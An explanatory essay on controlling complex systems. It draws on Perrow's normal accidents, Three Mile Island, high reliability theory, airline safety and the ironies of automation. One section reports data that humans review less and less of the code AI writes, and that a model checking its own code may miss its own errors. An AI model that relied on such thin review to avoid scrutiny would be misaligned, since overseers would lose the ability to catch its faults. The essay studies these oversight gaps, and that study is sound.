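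Log4j is a free library that programs written in Java use to record events. A flaw made public in December 2021 let attackers take over many of these programs by getting them to record a specially written line of text. Typing the line into a log-in box was sometimes enough. Log4j was part of thousands of products, and many organisations could not tell whether they were using it, because it came inside a product they had bought or inside another library. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode in 2022, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

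The volunteers who maintained Log4j soon released corrected versions, but finding all the copies took far longer. Most organisations needed a list of the libraries in their software. Making such a list is tedious, but it doesn't require fully understanding how every program works.

### How many responses does a controller need?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances that can affect the system.

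Suppose a controller has 4 possible responses to 12 kinds of disturbance, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller has to use at least one response for 3 or more disturbances, which then lead to at least 3 different outcomes. So even a perfect controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 12 ÷ 4 = 3.

A hypothetical waterworks illustrates the law. Dirt in the river water uses up between 1 and 12 milligrams per litre of the chlorine that the operator adds, depending on the day. The equipment can add only four different doses.

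| Chlorine used up by dirt (mg per litre) | Dose added | Chlorine left in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 4 | 3, 2 or 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 7 | 3, 2 or 1 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 10 | 3, 2 or 1 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | 13 | 3, 2 or 1 |

With twelve doses to choose from, the operator could leave the same amount of chlorine in the water every day. If the only dose were 13 milligrams, the amount left would vary from 1 to 12 milligrams. Four doses would keep it between 1 and 3 milligrams, which is enough control if any amount in that range is safe to drink.

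People can control a system without fully understanding it, provided that they can tell the disturbances apart and have a suitable response to each. An operator who chlorinates water doesn't need to know whether the dirt in it comes from rotting leaves or from sewage. She needs a meter that shows how much chlorine the water is using up, and a table that tells her which of four doses to add. If the meter breaks, she still has the four doses but can't tell which one to use.

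The law is less helpful with disturbances that nobody has foreseen. A solvent spill from a factory upstream would be a thirteenth kind of disturbance, one missing from the table. If chlorine does not remove the solvent, none of the four doses will make the water safe, and the chlorine meter may show nothing unusual.

The best responses to an unforeseen disturbance work whatever the cause. The operator can close the intake from the river and supply the city from a reservoir while chemists find out what is wrong. Stopping a system usually takes much less understanding than correcting it, so being able to stop it with little disruption can partly make up for not understanding it. If the city has no reservoir, she has to identify the solvent and find a way to remove it while people are drinking the water.

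### Testing, monitoring and proof

People can also learn what a system does by trying it out. Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tried combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he needs only about 500. Similarly, a test of a whole system may show only that something is wrong somewhere, but engineers who test one module at a time can settle whether each one works before they turn to the next.

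Testing cannot cover every case, even in small programs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. Testers therefore try a sample, usually of situations they have thought of, so they can easily miss the ones the designers missed too.

Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses. A software company can release a new version to a small number of users, watch the rate of errors, and restore the old version if the rate goes up, even before anyone knows the cause. But the company has to measure the right thing, and Winner gave an example of an organisation that didn't. During the American bombing of North Vietnam, military intelligence counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks destroyed, but did not specifically examine how this damage affected the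 enemy's ability and will to go on fighting. More destroyed bridges would therefore have looked like progress whether or not the bombing was working. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the bombing and concluded that it had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a written specification requires. A proof about the adding program would cover all 18 billion billion pairs of inputs at once. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported such a proof for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. They had to assume that the processor and the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, both worked correctly. A proof also cannot show that the specification describes the right behavior. Many commercial products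 have millions of lines of code, and proving all of it correct would be a huge task, so it makes more sense to reserve proof for small components that many others rely on, where a single fault would do the most damage.

### Lanier's argument from bad software

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, found some comfort in the poor quality of software. He was replying to technologists who expected machines to surpass people and take over, and he joked that if superintelligent robots were about to destroy humanity, a Windows crash would probably save it. He argued that computer chips had been improving exponentially but software had not. Large programs had become slow, bloated and so brittle that a small mistake could make them fail completely.

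Brittle software was a good reason in 2000 to doubt that machines would soon take over, but it makes dependence on machines more worrying. If a hospital cannot treat patients without its computers, those patients are in greater danger when the computers crash easily.

Lanier also insisted that specific people, through what they do, will be responsible for whatever technology brings about. This is attractive as a moral principle, but Winner's examples show how hard it can be to identify those people.

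Lanier based part of his argument on how badly people write large programs. AI systems now write a great deal of software. Their code may be more reliable than the software he complained about, but people also have far more of it to check.

### Code written by AI

*When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Merging code means adding it to the shared version that everyone works from. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

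These are the company's own figures, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was preparing to go public at the time. An earlier claim gives some reason for caution. When Anthropic's chief executive said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average for merged code across the company at about 50%. The newer figure is more clearly defined, as the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated.

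People could still control the code even if Claude wrote all of it, because it is ordinary code that an engineer can read line by line, change or delete. (AI models that make decisions themselves are harder to inspect.) But engineers need time to read the code and must still have the skill to judge it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

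Anthropic now has Claude check proposed code changes before engineers merge them. The company estimated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past skilled engineers, so catching a third would have been a real improvement, though most would still have got through. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote. A model that checks its own code may overlook the same problem twice.

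*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an anonymized, mid-sized company that sells business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as the goal itself.

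Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not clearly different from zero. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect remains uncertain.

The change in code review was much clearer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

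| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but nobody can tell from the records how many did.

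Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change written by AI, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages, and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

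The company could still change its code and undo its mistakes, so it had not lost control of its software. But it was relying more on automated reviewers to find problems. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to keep a record of the code that people no longer read. After an unexplained failure, engineers could at least use that record to see which code nobody had looked at.

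## Are accidents unavoidable in complex systems?

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, operators will eventually fail to understand a problem in time to prevent permanent damage, however hard everyone tries. The operators of a nuclear reactor, for example, may have only minutes to work out what is happening, whereas engineers can usually reverse a faulty software update and look for the cause later. If Perrow was right, people can never fully control such systems, even with better training.

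### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow started from the fact that equipment breaks, designers overlook things and operators make mistakes. Engineers add alarms and backups, so most failures stay small. Occasionally, though, two or more failures combine in a way nobody expected and defeat the safeguards. Perrow called this a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are unavoidable in certain systems, even if they are very rare. Suppose the world has 400 reactors, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. On average, there will be a serious accident somewhere every 25 years.

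Perrow worried about systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia article summarising the theory, illustrates interactive complexity by comparing an assembly line with a chemical plant. A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere that seems unrelated. Its operators also have to rely on instruments because they cannot see inside the pipes.

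Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts of a system. Each step has to follow the last immediately and in a fixed order, and substitutes are hard to find. When a dam gives way, nobody can hold back the water while engineers decide what to do. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week.

Perrow put the two properties together in a chart of industries. These are some of his examples:

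| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

In a nuclear plant, an unexpected problem can spread before anyone understands it. Unexpected problems are also common in a university, but staff have time to deal with them. A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand why.

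Perrow also thought that no organisation could be well suited to running such a plant. The plant is tightly coupled, so the response to a failure has to be fast and coordinated, which requires central control by people who can see the whole system. But it is also complex, and only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He found that managers usually preferred centralisation, and he saw no clear solution except to redesign the plants and accept lower efficiency. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he thought society should redesign the system, scale it back or give it up.

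### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. This water flowed through steam generators, where it boiled water in a separate loop to drive the turbine. It also had to cover the uranium fuel at all times to carry away heat. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, regulated the pressure.

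The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what happened. Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that operated some of the valves. Two seconds later the turbine shut down. The reactor's water grew hotter and its pressure rose, so a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. So far the safety equipment had worked as its designers intended.

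But even after the reactor shut down, radioactive material in the fuel produced about 6 percent as much heat as before, enough to destroy the reactor if nothing carried it away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before someone opened the valves. The Commission concluded that the delay made little difference to the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion.

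The serious damage came from the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A panel light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

Two minutes into the accident, another set of emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. If the operators had left these pumps running, the accident would have been minor. The reactor was running short of water, and steam bubbles forming in it were pushing water up into the pressurizer. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, and their training had taught them never to let that tank fill up. They had no gauge for the water in the reactor itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three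 Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. A few minutes after the pumps started, the operators shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The pipe from the relief valve was far too hot, but the crew were used to high readings because a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time. Soon after 5 a.m. the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam, and the operators turned them off to protect them. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the damage was severe, and more than half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. According to the NRC, people in the area received on average about a sixth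 of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a line quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019).

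The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also refused to put all the blame on the four men in the control room, but it did not think such an accident was unavoidable. It criticised their training, the confusing written procedures, the plant's management and the regulator. It also described a similar incident in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could lead to a very serious accident and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.

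Three Mile Island, Perrow's main case, is therefore weaker evidence that accidents are unavoidable than it first appears. The failures interacted in a way that baffled the operators, but one engineer had understood much of the problem in advance. Perrow could reply that even if the company had passed on the warning, some other combination of failures would have caught another crew unprepared. That may be true, but it can't be proved from this accident.

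During the accident, the operators lost control of a reactor that had already shut itself down, because it was still producing heat. The regulator could still change how the industry worked. It required better instruments and training, and put at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant.

By Perrow's own account, many of the worst industrial disasters since then do not fit the theory. He judged that the poison gas leak at Bhopal in India, the explosion at Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* all resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he said the same of the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima. He thought avoidable accidents continued to happen because companies were under pressure to produce, investigators were too ready to blame operators, and the public bore much of the cost. If he was right, those in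 charge could have prevented many of the deadliest accidents but had too little reason to do so.

### Why backups help less than they seem to

Engineers usually guard against failure by installing a second copy of an important part. If a safety valve fails once in every 1,000 uses, and an identical second valve fails independently of it, both will fail together once in a million uses (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

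Now suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of valve failures have a common cause that disables both valves, such as a mechanic fitting both wrongly. Both valves will then fail from a common cause 5 times in 100,000 uses (0.05 × 1/1,000), about fifty times as often as the engineers calculated.

The second valve is still worth having, because it reduces complete failures from one in 1,000 uses to about one in 20,000. But a third valve would hardly help if the same mechanic fitted it in the same way. Having a different mechanic fit the second valve, or buying it from another manufacturer, would help more. If this cut the share of common-cause failures from 5 percent to 1 percent, both valves would fail about once in 90,000 uses.

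*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the new oil plugs in every engine. An airliner has several engines so that it can survive losing one, but all three had received the same faulty maintenance.

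A safety device can cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Each joint in *Challenger*'s booster rockets had two rubber seals. In 1986, managers approved the launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed, but both failed and the seven astronauts died.

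### Organisations that seldom have accidents

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. Its leading members were Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. The group studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, air traffic control and commercial nuclear power. The psychologist Karl Weick developed similar ideas, and their account became known as high reliability theory.

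On an aircraft carrier, jets land a short time apart on a moving deck, and the crew must correctly set the steel cables that stop each one. At least three people share responsibility for the setting, supervised by the officer in charge of flight operations. The Navy has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Researchers also found that when air traffic was heavy, colleagues would gather round a busy controller to help watch for conflicts. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the political scientist Paul Schulman found that departments often disagreed about how the plant worked. He thought these disagreements made people more careful about changing anything.

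The researchers credited the good record of these organisations to several practices. Leaders put safety first, and staff trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. People resisted simple explanations, paid close attention to day-to-day operations, and let the most knowledgeable person take over in a crisis, regardless of rank. This last practice was an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because it let an organisation be centralised on an ordinary day and decentralised in an emergency. Weick added that such organisations cannot risk disasters in order to learn from them, so they have to learn from simulations and from stories about other people's mistakes.

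The evidence for these claims has a serious weakness. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then studied what they did. Organisations with bad records may have done many of the same things, and researchers would have to compare the two groups to find out.

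The organisations were also easier to run safely than they looked. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, hand aircraft between sectors by fixed rules, and keep them far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone landings or send aircraft elsewhere. According to Dulac and colleagues, these are relatively simple and loosely coupled systems, so their good records support Perrow's theory rather than refute it. Nuclear plants would be a better test, since Perrow considered them both complex and tightly coupled.

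Even the sailor's right to call off a landing depends on a safe alternative. When a pilot aborts a landing on a carrier, the sky around it is usually almost empty. At a busy airport, the aircraft may come too close to another one taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues report that this has caused near misses. So an organisation can let anyone stop the work only if its designers have already made stopping safe.

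### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. This history seemed hard to explain with Perrow's theory, because no American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. The forces that handled the weapons also had strict discipline, a lot of money and leaders who took safety seriously. Sagan searched the records for near-accidents to see whether the good practices described by high reliability researchers had prevented accidental explosions.

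He found many more dangerous incidents than the public knew about. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. The alarm also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove on to the runway and stopped them.

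In another case, in January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland. One of its tasks was to act as a backup by watching the American early-warning radar there, so that commanders would know whether the radar had gone silent because of an attack or a technical fault. The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, and commanders might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

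*Accidents, Normal* reports that Sagan tested both theories on these incidents and found high reliability theory inadequate. Perrow was summarising a finding that favoured his own theory, but he also described what Sagan had added to it. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from their mistakes, because separate units protected their own interests. The pressure to get the work done and a macho culture outweighed safety.

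Leveson and colleagues observe that the same incidents can be read as evidence that the country was lucky or that its defences held well. Both readings fit Volk Field, where an officer stopped the fighters, but only because he reached the runway in time. Sagan's findings weaken the claim that good organisation explains the clean record, since the organisations often fell short. But they do not prove that a nuclear explosion was bound to happen eventually.

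### Leveson and safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her co-authors criticise both theories. They accept Perrow's point that complexity and tight coupling make systems more dangerous, but argue that he was wrong to classify whole industries, because his chart does not match their accident records. It places airliners in the most dangerous corner, though they seldom crash, and most manufacturing in the safest, though oil refineries and some other plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

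Engineers usually have some choice over how tightly the parts of a system depend on one another. *Accidents, Normal* itself reports, for example, that Canadian reactors were more forgiving than American ones, though less efficient, because American companies had enlarged a compact Navy design to produce power more cheaply.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant may make its product reliably while poisoning its neighbours. An accident can also happen when every part works properly. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during its descent, which caused a brief signal in its sensors. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software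 both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would affect each other.

Leveson and her co-authors treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers first decide which conditions must never occur, such as two aircraft coming too close together. Someone must then be able to prevent each condition, know accurately what the system is doing, and learn promptly when something changes. Engineers can also simplify a system, or replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, instead of adding backups.

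In 2000, contaminated drinking water in the Canadian town of Walkerton made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. Dulac and colleagues describe how the province had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested water. Private laboratories took over the work, but no rule required them to tell the relevant ministries when they found dangerous bacteria. Officials still had authority over the water supply, but they no longer received the information they needed to exercise that authority. This kind of failure can occur even in a fairly simple system, and a rule change can fix it.

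The case for Leveson's approach is persuasive, but much of the evidence comes from people who developed it. In one study for NASA, they used a computer model to simulate managers trying to speed up the development of a spacecraft. In the model, this shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent and made the design much less safe, whereas attention to safety from the beginning saved both time and money. Managers can use such a model to find trade-offs they had missed, but its results are weaker evidence for the approach than a record of fewer accidents would be.

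When Leveson and colleagues wrote about the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines from flooding, it had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to a failure of its watertight hull. They warn that other organisations may find the programme hard to copy, because it concentrates on one kind of accident and the Navy has no competitors that could put it out of business while a submarine stays in port.

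Leveson and Perrow disagree less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Perrow also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to make them simpler and less tightly coupled. He doubted that companies would do this voluntarily because the safer design is often less efficient, a drawback that Leveson and her co-authors acknowledge. Whether accidents can be avoided therefore depends partly on who pays for the safer design.

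### The airline safety record

Commercial aviation is the best-documented test of whether people can manage a complex and dangerous system. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, compares several decades of records to estimate the risk that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or attack.

| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
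|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century, although aircraft gained far more electronics and software. Perrow conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that flying was already safer than staying at home, but he also wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents "on a monthly basis". Passenger numbers have more than doubled since then, yet the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted only one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, among roughly 40 million flights a year.

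The number of airline deaths in a single year proves little about safety, because one crash can kill hundreds of people. In June 2025 an Air India jet crashed in Ahmedabad and killed 241 of the 242 people on board. But the improvement in airline safety over several decades is too large to be luck. It refutes the strongest version of Perrow's theory, that trying harder does little to make such systems safer.

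Nobody knows exactly how much each change contributed. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, credits the systems approach to safety, but airlines also acquired better engines, flight simulators and devices that warn pilots of a collision. Cockpit automation has also caused some accidents. Aviation has advantages that many other industries lack. Airlines make millions of similar flights, so investigators can spot patterns. Flight recorders usually survive a crash, and because a crash destroys one aircraft and not the whole industry, other airlines can learn from it. Regulators can also ground a faulty type of aircraft while other types keep flying.

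### Rare catastrophes

A good safety record is much weaker evidence about catastrophes that might happen once in a century. Leveson and colleagues note that in more than 60 years no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. If the true risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without an accidental explosion would still have been about 55 percent (0.99^60). Even at 5 percent a year, the chance would have been almost 5 percent. A clean 60-year record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 percent a year from one of 1 in 10,000.

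A change can also reduce the number of ordinary accidents while making a catastrophe more likely. Suppose that accidents in some industry kill 300 people a year. The whole industry adopts a single control program, which halves the deaths to 150. But each year the program has a one in 1,000 chance of failing everywhere at once and killing a million people. That adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year, bringing the total to 1,150, almost four times the original figure. Yet the industry has a 97 percent chance of going 30 years without the catastrophe, and during that time its safety record will look twice as good as before. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies wherever many organisations rely on the same system.

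Near misses can provide an earlier warning, if someone counts them. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. US airlines had gone almost 16 years without a crash on that scale. The National Transportation Safety Board then looked back through just over three years of records from the airport and found 85 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

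The chemical industry had similar warnings. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Accidents, Normal*. Hundreds of plants that could cause a disaster on that scale had operated for decades without one. But the US government later calculated that on 17 occasions in 20 years, American plants had released enough dangerous chemicals to cause another Bhopal. Each time, other conditions for a disaster were missing, such as a wind blowing towards a crowded, unwarned neighbourhood.

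## What happens to human skill when machines do the work?

When a system runs for decades without a serious failure, the people in charge of it get almost no practice dealing with one. Automation adds to the problem because machines take over the everyday work through which operators used to learn how the system behaves. When something goes wrong, operators may have to take control of a process they have rarely run themselves.

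### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) traced this problem to how engineers decide what to automate. An engineer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable will give as much of their work as possible to a machine. The operators keep the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, which tend to include emergencies. They have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

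Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

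Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge of the plant, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Even an expert needs time to work out what a process is doing. Operators of manual plants would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time.

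Watching the machine is also hard. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control.

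The last difficulty Bainbridge described is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, then asks the operators to check those decisions. She called this an impossible task. The operators can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Her paper explains how people could reach Kaczynski's fourth step, in which they become unable to make the decisions themselves, without anyone being lazy or foolish. But her argument does not predict how much skill people lose, or how fast. Three decades later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to her paper in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* and used case studies from three fields to look for ironies that persisted.

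### Lost skill, reduced attention and undue trust

People who perform badly after working with a machine have not necessarily lost any skill. Suppose a pharmacist has let a program calculate doses for ten years. He may no longer be able to calculate them by hand, or he may never have learned because the program was always there. Researchers call both deskilling. But he may still be able to do the sums and have stopped looking closely at the prescriptions, which is a lapse of attention. Or he may notice an odd dose and approve it because he trusts the program too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Lessons in arithmetic would help only with deskilling.

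In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured undue trust in machines. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 percent to 45 percent. Deskilling cannot explain the difference, because the same doctors did well and badly in the same experiment. But they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual.

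### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The accident is the standard example of a crew who had to take over from a machine without warning.

The slides for the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, describe what happened on Air France 447. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against stalling. The captain had already left the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), so two copilots were flying.

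The pilots could have kept the aircraft safe by holding a standard nose angle and engine power until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, one copilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot mostly kept it raised. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and did not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

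Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The crew had to take over when the instruments were least reliable, and they had only seconds to work out why. She had used an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that operators have to stabilise because they cannot shut it down.

But it is doubtful that the copilots had lost a skill, because they had never trained at high altitude in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The design also misled them. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the copilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before and kept control.

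The accident was also avoidable without any change in the pilots' skill. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes were deficient, and AVweb reports that the airline had begun replacing them two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied the icing problem and decided not to require replacement. Air France 447 shows that a crew can depend on an automatic system without being ready to take over from it, but better probes or a few hours in a simulator might have prevented the crash.

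### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, an automatic function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had added MCAS because the model's larger engines tended to tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

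Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a replacement sensor was giving readings 21 degrees too high. The readings triggered MCAS, an automatic function that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. Neither of them knew MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The company had assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure like any other stabiliser fault and switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption without reproducing the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

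A different crew had flown the same aircraft the night before with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they switched off the motor, moved the stabiliser by hand and flew on to Jakarta. Skill and luck were enough to save the aircraft, even though the crew did not know about MCAS. But their report was incomplete, and the next pilots did not learn what the earlier crew had done.

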